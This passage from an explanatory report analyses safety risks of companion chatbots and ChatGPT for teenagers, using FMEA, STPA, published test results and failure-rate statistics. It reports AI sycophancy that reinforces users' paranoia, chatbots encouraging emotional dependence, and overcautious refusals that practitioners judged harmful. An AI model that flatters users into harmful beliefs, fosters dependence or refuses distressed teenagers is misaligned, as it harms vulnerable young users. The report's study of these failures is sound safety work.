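In October 2025 Character.AI took a more drastic measure, announcing that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Until then it would limit them to two hours a day at first and lower the limit over the following weeks. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and a buyer won its chat platform at auction in December, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

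Closing the chat removes the hazard for teenagers the age check identifies. A company that still wants to offer teenagers a companion chatbot has to reduce the risk instead, so it needs to know how the product could hurt them.

### Rating the failure of each part

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list a product's components, ask how each could fail and work out what the failure would do to the user. The method goes back to military projects of the 1940s, according to Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*. Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (*S*), frequency of occurrence (*O*) and difficulty of detection (*D*), and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number:

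priority = *S* × *O* × *D*

The scores below are invented, for a companion chatbot that serves users aged 13 to 17.

| Component | Failure | *S* | *O* | *D* | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age check | Admits an 11-year-old | 7 | 6 | 7 | 294 |
| Safety filter | Misses an explicit message about suicide | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Alert system | Loses an alert on its way to staff | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
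| Memory | Brings up another user's secret | 8 | 1 | 5 | 40 |

The team would start with the age check, though a careful team would also act on any failure with a severity of 10, whatever its priority number. The table is quick to make and gives each engineer something specific to fix.

Suppose a lonely 15-year-old tells the chatbot every evening that nobody at school likes her. The chatbot replies with sympathy. The safety filter, a separate program that checks each message, lets everything through because she never mentions self-harm. The memory function correctly retrieves the previous day's quarrel. After a month, she has stopped answering her friends' messages.

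Every component did what its designers intended, so the team has no obvious failure to score. The team could add "agrees with the user too readily" to the table, but only if someone already suspected the problem. Even then, the table could not show how the teenager's isolation changes what she writes, which in turn changes the chatbot's replies.

### How a belief can grow between user and chatbot

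*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson et al., 2025) describes this process as a feedback loop. People tend to like replies that support what they already believe, so training on their ratings can make a model sycophantic. Each agreeable reply strengthens the user's belief, and the user's next message expresses it more strongly. The model bases its replies on the conversation so far, so they shift in the same direction. In psychiatry, *folie à deux* means a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

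The researchers tested the idea with two copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. One played a user with some degree of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personalities, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. The two exchanged ten turns about a worrying event at work. Across 300 simulations, greater paranoia in either the user or the chatbot increased paranoia in the other.

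No human took part in the experiment, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The results are therefore evidence about how a model adapts to a paranoid user, but not about how a person responds, a limit that Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge. Two of them are psychiatrists who have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania, though such reports cannot establish that a chatbot caused the illness.

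Dependence may grow in the same way. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies, from OpenAI and MIT, that linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness and emotional dependence, especially among the most isolated participants. Lonely people may chat more, and chatting more may also make them lonelier. If both are true, loneliness and heavy use would reinforce each other.

A small invented model shows why such a loop is hard to detect. Suppose a bad day at school leads a teenager to spend 10 extra minutes with the chatbot, and the extra time on any day is *g* times the extra time on the day before. After *n* days, it is

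extra minutes = 10 × *g*^*n*

After 90 days, the effect of the bad day fades to under 2 minutes if *g* is 0.98 but grows to 59 minutes if *g* is 1.02, though in reality the growth would level off at some point. A tester who watched only the first two days couldn't tell these cases apart, because the difference would be between 9.8 and 10.2 extra minutes, and a teenager's evenings vary too much for that to show.

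Current safeguards are poorly suited to this kind of harm. Dohnány and colleagues note that companies often test models in short simulated conversations, whereas real ones can last for days. Content filters are designed to catch openly harmful messages and are much less sensitive to gradual change.

### STPA on an invented companion

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is better suited to such loops because analysts study the interactions between the parts. Leveson, whose criticism of safety cases appeared in the first section, developed the method with John Thomas. They treat safety as a control problem. An accident can happen even when every component works, if nobody has the authority or the information to keep the whole system safe.

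This illustrative analysis covers an invented companion chatbot with 200,000 weekly users aged 13 to 17. The operator, the company that makes the chatbot available, has a safety team that works weekdays from nine to five. Parents can set a daily time limit.

The analysts begin with *losses*, meaning damage to something that the people involved value:

- L1: a teenager dies or suffers a serious injury.
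- L2: a teenager's mental health becomes lastingly worse.
- L3: a teenager loses friendships, sleep or schooling.
- L4: a teenager's private disclosures reach the wrong person.

The analysts also draw a *system boundary* around what the operator and parents can control, which here includes the app, the safety team and the settings at home. Schools and therapists are outside it. The analysts look for hazards within the boundary that could lead to these losses.

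| Hazard | Losses |
|---|---|
| H1: A teenager is at risk of suicide, and no person who could help knows | L1, L2 |
| H2: The conversation is strengthening a teenager's harmful belief | L1, L2, L3 |
| H3: Chatting is replacing sleep, schoolwork or friends | L2, L3 |
| H4: A teenager in distress suddenly loses the chatbot's support | L1, L2 |
| H5: A disclosure reaches someone who may hurt the teenager | L1, L2, L4 |

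Next, the analysts map the *control structure*. A *controller* is a person, organisation or program that can issue commands, and *feedback* is the information the controller receives about the effects of those commands. Analysts usually draw the structure as a diagram with the most powerful controller at the top, but a table can hold the same information.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
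| Operator, including its safety team | Sets the model's instructions and the filter's threshold; updates the model; contacts teenagers or parents | Time spent, ratings, complaints, alerts from the filter |
| Parent | Sets a time limit; removes the app; arranges help | Weekly total of minutes; how the teenager seems at home |
| Safety filter | Lets a message through; replaces the chat with a crisis notice; alerts the safety team | The latest message and reply |
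| Model | Replies; suggests activities; sends reminders to come back | The conversation so far and stored memories |
| Teenager | Writes messages; rates replies; chooses the character | The model's replies |

The last two rows form the loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe, in which the teenager and the model influence each other. "Command" is a crude word for a friendly reply, and Rismani and colleagues concede that the method's language of control and feedback misses much of what happens in relationships.

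The feedback column shows several gaps. The filter receives only one message and reply at a time, so it cannot detect a belief that has grown over three weeks. A parent who reads "90 minutes a day" cannot tell whether the teenager spent the time joking or despairing. The operator sees only time spent and ratings, and a teenager who depends on the chatbot will probably spend a lot of time on it and rate it highly, so growing dependence looks like success in the operator's figures.

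Garcia alleges similar gaps. If her allegations are accurate, Sewell's parents saw him withdraw, his therapist saw the symptoms, and the company had his conversations with the chatbot, but nobody who could have helped him had all three pieces of information.

### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

The analysts now take each command in the table and ask how it could create a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of *unsafe control action*. The controller may fail to give a needed command, give a harmful one, give a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop one too soon or too late.

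| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The filter sends no alert when a teenager has written about feeling hopeless for three weeks without mentioning suicide | H1 |
| Wrongly given | The model agrees with a teenager that all her friends are against her | H2 |
| Wrongly given | The safety team alerts a parent when the teenager has written about being afraid of that parent | H5 |
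| Wrong time or order | The filter closes the chat before a member of the safety team has joined it | H4 |
| Wrong duration: too long | The model continues a role-play for four hours on a school night | H3 |
| Wrong duration: too short | The safety team closes an alert after one unanswered message | H1 |

Each entry has to include the context because the same command may be safe in other circumstances. For example, alerting a parent is often the best thing the safety team can do, but always doing so would endanger teenagers whose parents are the cause of the problem.

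### Two loss scenarios

The analysts then explain how each unsafe action could come about. The following two *loss scenarios* are invented.

In the slow-decline scenario, a girl falls out with her two closest friends and tells the chatbot that she ruins every friendship. The chatbot replies with sympathy and stores the quarrel in its memory. The next evening it prompts her about the friends by name, and she adds new grievances. Over three weeks, her messages go from "they're angry with me" to "everyone would be happier without me". The filter raises no alert, because its threshold is a risk score of 0.7 and none of her messages scores above 0.4. Her mother sees that she's using the app for 90 minutes a day, which is within the agreed limit. The operator's staff see her high ratings and take her for a satisfied user.

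The cause is a lack of feedback. No controller compares what she writes now with what she wrote three weeks ago. Lowering the filter's threshold to 0.4 would flag her last message, but it would also flag messages from thousands of teenagers who have had an ordinary bad day.

Late on a Saturday night, a boy tells the chatbot about abuse he has never mentioned to anyone and says he wants to die. The filter works as designed. It replaces the conversation with a notice that gives a helpline number, locks the chat for 24 hours, and alerts the safety team, who will read the message on Monday morning. The boy does not ring the number. He concludes that he said something wrong and from then on avoids the words that triggered the notice, so the filter receives less information about him than before.

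Here the safeguard creates a hazard. Its designers assumed that stopping the conversation would make the boy safe, and they gave the system no way to find out what he did next. In an FMEA, the team might have scored the filter as a success because it detected the message.

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, use the term *abrupt refusal secondary harm* for the damage done when a chatbot suddenly cuts off a conversation for safety reasons. They describe a user who felt complete empathy from a chatbot until an automated safety warning interrupted the conversation, leaving the user distressed and isolated. They point out that in psychotherapy, ending treatment suddenly without a transition counts as abandonment. Their evidence is mainly an argument from counselling theory and one anonymous user's post, which is enough to put the hazard in the hazard log but not to estimate how often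 the harm occurs.

They propose ending such conversations in stages. The chatbot would explain its safety rules before any crisis arises. In a crisis, it would acknowledge the user's distress, explain which limit applies, offer at least two safe options (such as contacting a helpline or a trusted person) and help plan the next step.

Nobody has tested the proposal in a trial, and it could worsen other hazards in the table. In one of Ni and Yang's sample replies, the chatbot invites the user to stay within "what's safe for both of us", as if it could come to harm too. This might comfort a distressed 14-year-old, but it also encourages them to believe that the character is a person. A long, warm farewell also keeps the teenager talking to the chatbot when the aim is for them to reach a human.

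Withdrawing a whole product can create the same hazard. Some teenagers had probably relied on Character.AI's characters for months when the company stopped offering them open-ended chat. The company lowered the daily limit over several weeks, which gave them some time to adjust, but a teenager in crisis might have needed more than a gradual reduction.

### Safety requirements and their costs

The analysts turn the scenarios and unsafe actions into requirements.

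| Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| R1: The filter assesses each teenager's messages from the past 30 days together and alerts the safety team if they are getting worse | The filter could not detect the slow decline |
| R2: Before every update, the operator compares the model's replies to the same hopeless message after 10 messages and after 500 | The operator did not know how a long history changed the replies |
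| R3: The operator does not treat longer sessions or high ratings as evidence of success | Dependence looked like satisfaction |
| R4: In a crisis, role-play stops, but the chat stays open with a helpline on screen until a member of the safety team joins | The filter locked the boy out |
| R5: The safety team is on duty whenever the chat is open and keeps each alert open until it has reached the teenager or a trusted adult | Nobody read the alert until Monday, or someone closed it too soon |
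| R6: Before alerting a parent, the safety team checks whether that parent may be a danger | A disclosure reached the wrong person |
| R7: Role-play ends after an hour, with a warning ten minutes before | The chatbot kept a teenager up late |

R1 would be expensive. Ni and Yang report an OpenAI estimate that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the same rate, 300 of 200,000 teenagers would show these signs in a week. If the improved filter detected 80 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, the safety team would receive 240 correct alerts and about 2,000 false ones. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take nearly 750 hours a week, or the full-time work of 20 people.

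Raising the filter's threshold would save staff time but miss more teenagers in danger. Reviewing a month of private messages also increases the risk to privacy (L4), and teenagers who know about the reviews may write less openly. These effects could create new hazards, so the analysts must repeat the analysis with R1 in place.

R4 and R5 depend on each other. Keeping the chat open on a Saturday night is hard to justify if the boy would be alone with the model until Monday. An operator that cannot pay for night staff could close the chat to everyone at ten each evening. Some teenagers would still lose support when they wanted it, but they would know the closing time in advance and would be less likely to see it as a response to what they had confided.

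In a safety case, the operator would enter the hazards in its log and turn the requirements into sub-claims, each with its own evidence. For R2, the evidence could be the results of the 500-message tests. The homework chatbot's maker merely assumed that its log contained every credible hazard. This analysis would give some support to that statement, because a reviewer can check whether the analysts considered all four kinds of unsafe action for every command.

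The reviewer also has to check the control structure, because if it omits a controller, the analysis will miss the hazards involving that controller. The invented structure, for example, omits other users. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that Character.AI has had a group chat in which people can talk to one another as well as to the characters. If the invented product also had a group chat, the analysts would have to consider what an adult posing as a teenager could do in it.

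### Studies of these methods on AI

Shalaleh Rismani, an engineer at McGill University, has worked on three studies of how FMEA or STPA could be used for AI. For one of them, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), she and her colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked with machine learning in industry about how they managed social and ethical risks and what they thought of the two methods. The researchers concluded that both methods could give structure to work that companies did inconsistently, but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. The interviewees gave first reactions, so the study shows that the methods appealed to them but not how well they would use them.

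In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), the researchers then tried both methods on a text-to-image model, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and on its use by professional artists. They examined data preparation, the connections between models, and the artists' own work. With both methods, they found social and ethical problems as well as technical faults, many of which came from interactions between models, people or teams. They did not complete a full analysis with either method, so the study does not show which one finds more problems.

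Rismani and colleagues' 2024 study is the most detailed. They applied STPA to three AI systems and drew control diagrams for three boundaries of each system. They used the experience to write PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people without training in safety engineering.

| System | How the researchers gathered information | Example of a problem they identified |
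|---|---|---|
| A Dutch statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies | A meeting with its developer and a published paper | A doctor who does not understand the reason for an alarm orders the wrong test |
| A Canadian system that learns how much insulin to give each patient | Monthly meetings with two researchers | The pump fails to release enough insulin at the right time |
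| Text-to-image models that artists use to plan videos | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants | Developers choose a poor threshold for the safety filter |

STPA's four steps needed few changes, but the researchers had to broaden the list of losses to include non-physical ones, such as an artist's loss of creativity or a patient's loss of autonomy. They also found that many problems began inside organisations. In the text-to-image case, the people who built a model often had no contact with those who prepared its data, and a reviewer might not have time to set safety requirements before the launch date. Testing the finished model would be unlikely to reveal either cause.

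FMEA would also find the pump failure. The missing contact between teams is better evidence for STPA, since no component has failed. But Rismani and colleagues did not ask another group to analyse the same systems with FMEA, so they cannot say how many more hazards STPA found. The lead author did the analyses, her co-authors reviewed them, and four graduate students tried a draft of the guideline. A team with different values might have listed different losses. The researchers also warn that a poor analysis could falsely reassure outsiders.

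None of the three systems was a companion chatbot. The insulin system comes closest in that it acts on a patient repeatedly and adjusts to the results. But it can measure blood sugar every few minutes, while the operator of a companion chatbot has no comparable measure of loneliness.

None of the three studies measured whether a product harmed fewer people after its makers had used either method. A direct test would assign some product teams to STPA and others to their usual review, and compare the harm to their users. Serious injuries are rare enough that the test would need a very large number of users, as the example of the assistant's memory showed. Researchers could more easily take a product with known incidents, give its original design to analysts who had not heard of those incidents, and count how many the analysts predicted.

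## Testing ChatGPT for teenagers as evidence for a safety claim

After a hazard analysis, a company knows what its chatbot must not do, but it still has to show that the chatbot doesn't do it. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests. ChatGPT is a useful example because OpenAI has published some of its own test results, and outsiders have tested how ChatGPT and similar models treat teenagers.

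A safety case for the claim "ChatGPT is acceptably safe for a 15-year-old" would need at least four sub-claims. The first three are about ChatGPT's behavior: it does not help a teenager do something dangerous, it detects when a teenager is in danger and directs them to people who can help, and it does not encourage dependence. The fourth is that the teenager's account actually has the protections that the rest of the argument relies on.

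In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information related to self-harm, according to *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026). Even if the allegations are all true, they describe one teenager's conversations, and a safety claim also depends on how often such conversations happen.

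### OpenAI's safeguards and its own figures

In early September 2025 OpenAI announced a 120-day plan for protecting teenagers and people in crisis, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Parental controls followed that month. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would automatically give under-18s a protected version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced the current version on 18 August.

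ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters and features rather than a separate model. OpenAI switches it on for accounts it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's rules for this version bar the model from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. Some users state their age, and for others *age prediction* software estimates it from signs such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT.

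Parents who link their account to their child's can block ChatGPT at set hours and receive alerts about suicide, self-harm, violence or disordered eating. Teenagers can use ChatGPT without a linked parent and can unlink at any time. Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's use of technology, runs the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute warned in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that parental controls do not help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

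OpenAI's best-known figures are from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, the figure used in the previous section. That was about 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* (2025). OpenAI also estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model and other new safeguards had cut by 65 per cent the rate at which replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards.

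That reduction is hard to use in a safety case without the starting rate. If one reply in ten fell short before the update, about one in 29 did afterwards, but if the starting rate was one in 1,000, the new rate was about one in 2,900. OpenAI reported that the pass rate on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations rose from 77 to 91 per cent. However, it had chosen those conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use.

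OpenAI's newer evidence is more limited. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, so the same 0.15 per cent would now be 1.5 million people. OpenAI has added tests for under-18s to its system cards, but the launch post for the teen version includes no acceptance criterion, such as a maximum share of crises that ChatGPT may miss.

### The same prompts before and after the launch

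*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, covers more than 4,000 prompts in all. The institute tested teenagers' accounts in July and August 2026 and ran the same prompts again after the launch, from 25 August to 28 September. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, and testers recorded what each reply offered.

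| Share of replies to the 201 prompts that... | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| offered any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| contained a question | nearly all | 13% |

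If the prompts were independent, chance could move the first three rates by eight or nine percentage points. The fall from 77 to 74 per cent is therefore not evidence of a change, but the fall in the hotline rate probably reflects a real change. The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI could also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused the fall.

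On 7 October the Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The Institute requires a product to respond adequately to at least 95 per cent of the relevant prompts for each of five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating. ChatGPT did better at withholding direct help with dangerous acts. It generally did not provide self-harm methods or restrictive eating plans, and it refused sexual role-play. Clinicians judged much of what it wrote about mental health to be sound.

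The Institute's headline finding was that ChatGPT missed more than one in four crisis referrals. That figure does not count advice to talk to a trusted adult as a referral, because the Institute scored it separately. Only 6 per cent of replies left that advice out, while 26 per cent offered no other resource. So at least 20 of those 26 percentage points, or about three-quarters of the misses, were replies that did tell the teenager to talk to an adult, though whether that was enough depends on the adult.

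The testers also opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and posed as teenagers in crisis for five minutes to an hour. None of the parents' accounts received an alert. OpenAI replied that much of this testing may have happened before the parental controls were active, because linking takes about three hours to come into effect. The Institute found that some accounts had been linked for longer than that, but did not publish how many.

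In the main tests, which ran for weeks, parents' accounts received four alerts. The Institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is. OpenAI's explanation fits these four alerts just as well, because those accounts had been linked for a long time. However, some linked accounts passed three hours without an alert, which is evidence against OpenAI's explanation. Repeating the test on accounts linked the previous day would settle most of the dispute.

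One of the invented teenagers, 14-year-old "Amara", lived with an abusive father. Alerting the linked parent might have put her in more danger than sending no alert, as in the hazard analysis of the companion chatbot. A test that counts every missing alert as a failure cannot detect that danger.

Age prediction raised a similar dispute. Testers registered accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then wrote as young teenagers for seven days and about 1,000 prompts. ChatGPT's replies referred to the user as 13, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some weaker protections in the meantime. A seven-day test therefore can't show that age prediction fails, though it does show that a 13-year-old can go a week without the full safeguards.

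OpenAI disputes that the overall result shows how its safeguards work in practice. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, though this would more obviously tempt it to be lenient than harsh.

The Institute called ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers in 2025, as KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* noted, and changed the rating to "high risk" that October. Its tests became more demanding over the same period, so the harsher rating does not show that ChatGPT became more dangerous.

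### When the teenager pushes back

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond when teenagers don't take their advice. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and an AI model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. When the chatbot offered help or set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, such as agreeing or refusing to tell a parent. They ran 983 versions of the scenarios on 18 chatbots, producing 32,555 conversations, which a second AI model judged against 22 safety criteria.

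Each chatbot went through the scenarios twice, once without special instructions and once with instructions based on OpenAI's principles for under-18s.

| Failure rate across the 18 chatbots | No instructions | Teen instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

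The instructions helped most where they told the chatbot to stop doing something. They did not help it recognise a teenager who only hinted at suicide. When a teenager kept pushing against a limit, the failure rate for diagnosing mental illness rose by 11.8 percentage points without the instructions and by 9.9 with them.

Failure rates this high partly reflect how Mock and colleagues counted. They counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of the scenario's roughly nine versions. A chatbot that failed 10 per cent of conversations at random would have a 61 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁹) of failing at least one of nine. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but 24.9 per cent is not the chance that a given teenager's conversation goes wrong.

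The study is also only indirect evidence about ChatGPT. The researchers tested models through developer interfaces, without the filters and parental alerts that OpenAI adds to its app. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate without instructions, at 14 per cent, but it ran at its maximum reasoning setting, which a teenager with a free account may not get.

### What counts as a good answer

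These percentages all depend on someone's definition of a good reply. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) asked 19 American social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people to judge chatbot replies. Each saw two or three invented messages from a young person, with two real chatbot replies to each message, and said whether each reply would leave the young person better or worse off.

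The practitioners consistently saw refusals as harmful. One pointed out that a lonely student who finally asks for help and gets none may learn never to ask again. They also objected to some replies that contained nothing forbidden. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot suggested gifts without mentioning the age difference. Cha and colleagues distinguish *surface-level safety* (avoiding prohibited content) from *practical safety* (improving the young person's situation, or at least not making it worse).

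In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) share Ni and Yang's concern about cutting off a user in crisis. They also report that the industry has not agreed on what counts as an appropriate reply to a suicidal user.

The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* is "not_unsafe", which means that an automated grader found nothing in the reply that company policy forbids. OpenAI also scores replies against fuller descriptions of ideal behaviour, which clinicians helped review.

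Suppose a 15-year-old writes that she has failed her exams and that everyone would be better off without her. The table shows how four replies would probably fare under each standard.

| Reply | OpenAI's "not_unsafe" | Common Sense Media's referral score | SAFE-Teen's suicide criteria | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it can't discuss this | Pass | Miss | Fail | Harmful |
| Tells her to talk to her mother tonight | Pass | Miss | Fail, because it does not check for danger | Good or dangerous, depending on the mother |
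| Gives a helpline number and nothing else | Pass | Referral | Fail, for the same reason | Useful but cold |
| Asks if she is thinking of suicide, gives a helpline and helps her choose an adult to tell | Pass | Referral | Pass | Close to what most wanted |

A company could therefore truthfully report a "not_unsafe" score of 99 per cent for a chatbot that refuses every distressed teenager. The score would support the sub-claim that ChatGPT does not help with dangerous acts, but it would not measure whether ChatGPT directs teenagers to help. Using it as evidence that ChatGPT does so would be open to a *defeater*, a reason to doubt the step from evidence to claim.

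Experts also disagree with one another. One practitioner in Cha and colleagues' study thought that advising a particular child to go to their mother could be very dangerous, while another endorsed the advice. When clinicians rated replies for OpenAI, they agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. A company would struggle to argue that fewer than 1 per cent of replies are bad when experts disagree about roughly a quarter of them. It could instead make a narrower claim that experts can judge more consistently, for example that ChatGPT gives a helpline number whenever a teenager states a plan to die.

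### What a perfect score can prove

Suppose the company settles on such a claim and ChatGPT passes all of *n* tests. Let *p* be the true chance that it fails in any one conversation. The chance of *n* passes in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A large *p* would make a perfect score very unlikely, so statisticians look for the value of *p* at which it would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

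Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* tests produce no failures, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*, which the section on the NHS applied to an intake chatbot.

Suppose ChatGPT has 50 million weekly users aged 13 to 17, which would be 5 per cent of its users. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 per cent applies to them, 75,000 teenagers a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also that each shows these signs in one conversation a week.

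| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per week, at most | Failures per year, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 750 | 39,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 7.5 | 390 |

The true number could be zero in both rows, but 300 tests without a failure cannot rule out 750 failures a week. To lower that limit to one failure a year, the company would need nearly 12 million tests without a failure.

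Most failures would not lead to a death. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. The company would still have to decide how many failures are tolerable. A chatbot that only just met Common Sense Media's threshold of 95 per cent could fail 3,750 of these teenagers a week.

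The same reasoning limits what critics can prove. Suppose five of the Institute's new accounts had been linked for long enough to trigger alerts, and none did. The approximation is unreliable for so few accounts, but the exact equation gives an upper limit for the alert rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 per cent. Five accounts without an alert would therefore be compatible with a system that sends alerts nearly half the time, though they would be very strong evidence against one that works 95 per cent of the time.

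The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. In SAFE-Teen, each chatbot had about 900 conversations under each set of instructions. If a chatbot had passed them all, the rule would give an upper limit of 0.33 per cent on its failure rate. But those conversations came from only 106 scenarios, and versions of the same scenario may pass or fail together. In the worst case, the effective sample size is 106 and the limit rises to 2.8 per cent.

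### From test accounts to a real 15-year-old

It would be unethical to test a chatbot's safety on suicidal teenagers, so testers use substitutes. Clinicians rated SAFE-Teen's simulated teenager "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five, but no teenagers checked its messages. Even a realistic simulation has no friendships to lose and cannot become attached to the chatbot, so it cannot reproduce the feedback loop in which a user's beliefs and a chatbot's replies reinforce each other. These tests are much better evidence about how a chatbot replies than about whether teenagers become dependent on it.

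The test conversations are also short. Practitioners in Cha and colleagues' study judged replies to single messages, and SAFE-Teen stopped at 20 exchanges. Short tests may miss failures that appear later, although OpenAI reported in 2025 that its newest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable in longer conversations. But some safeguards seem to depend on the length of a single chat. Common Sense Media's testers saw only two break reminders, both in chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions with almost 400 prompts spread across several chats. A teenager who opens a new chat for each subject could therefore talk for hours without a reminder.

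Automated graders add their own errors. On 30 conversations, Mock and colleagues' AI judge matched the majority of clinicians 91 per cent of the time, but in most of those matches both sides had found that a criterion did not apply. On the 58 replies that both scored, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The clinicians also disagreed with one another at times, so some of the disagreement may not come from errors by the judge.

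The rule of three gives too low a limit on the failure rate if the grader overlooks failures. If the grader catches a share *s* of the real failures, the limit becomes 3/(*s* × *n*). With 300 perfect scores from a grader that catches 60 per cent of failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.7 per cent, instead of 1 per cent. Clinicians could estimate *s* by checking a sample of the replies that the grader passed.

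OpenAI can also change ChatGPT the day after a test. In the 2025 test *Fake Friend*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, ChatGPT gave dangerous medication doses to people posing as teenagers. That result was a good reason to improve ChatGPT, but it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. Passed tests go out of date just as quickly. Between the Institute's two rounds, only weeks apart, the share of replies to prompts about depression that named a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent, so a safety case that relied on the July results would have been wrong by September.

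Different users may get different versions on the same day. During a tester's simulated psychotic crisis, ChatGPT asked the tester to compare two replies and give feedback on a new version. A safety case for ChatGPT therefore has to specify which versions it covers.

### Monitoring after release

OpenAI can observe real teenagers using the current version over months, which no outside tester can do. It already estimates failure rates in ordinary use, and it based its claim of a 65 per cent reduction on such estimates. However, the relevant conversations are hard to find. If 0.15 per cent of users show signs of suicidal planning, reviewers would have to check about 200,000 randomly chosen users to find 300 who do.

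OpenAI therefore uses software to flag likely cases. If ChatGPT and the flagging software both miss a teenager who only hints at suicide, the failure won't appear in the statistics. As with the NHS intake chatbot, reviewers would also need to read a sample of conversations that raised no alert.

The figures are also hard to interpret without a denominator. In reply to Common Sense Media, OpenAI told Fried that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s during the test period. That could mean better referrals, more distressed teenagers, or more hotlines shown to people who don't need them. The Institute's psychiatrists thought none of its 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one for 27 of them. The share of at-risk teenagers who received a referral would be more useful. For parental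 alerts, OpenAI could publish how many families have linked accounts, how quickly alerts arrive and how often they are mistaken.

None of this would show what a teenager did after closing the app. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that researchers had evaluated few of the proposed safeguards, and had often tested technical performance rather than protection from harm. Deaths are too rare for a quick comparison, but a company could ask teenagers a week after a crisis referral whether they had talked to anyone.

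Suppose 40 per cent say yes after one style of reply and 45 per cent after another. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 1,600 teenagers in each group for a good chance of detecting that difference. If 75,000 teenagers a week show signs of suicidal planning, the trial could fill both groups within days, even if only one in 20 agreed to take part. Both styles of reply would have to be ones clinicians already consider acceptable, because some of the teenagers would be in real danger.

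## California's child-safety risk assessments and audits for chatbots

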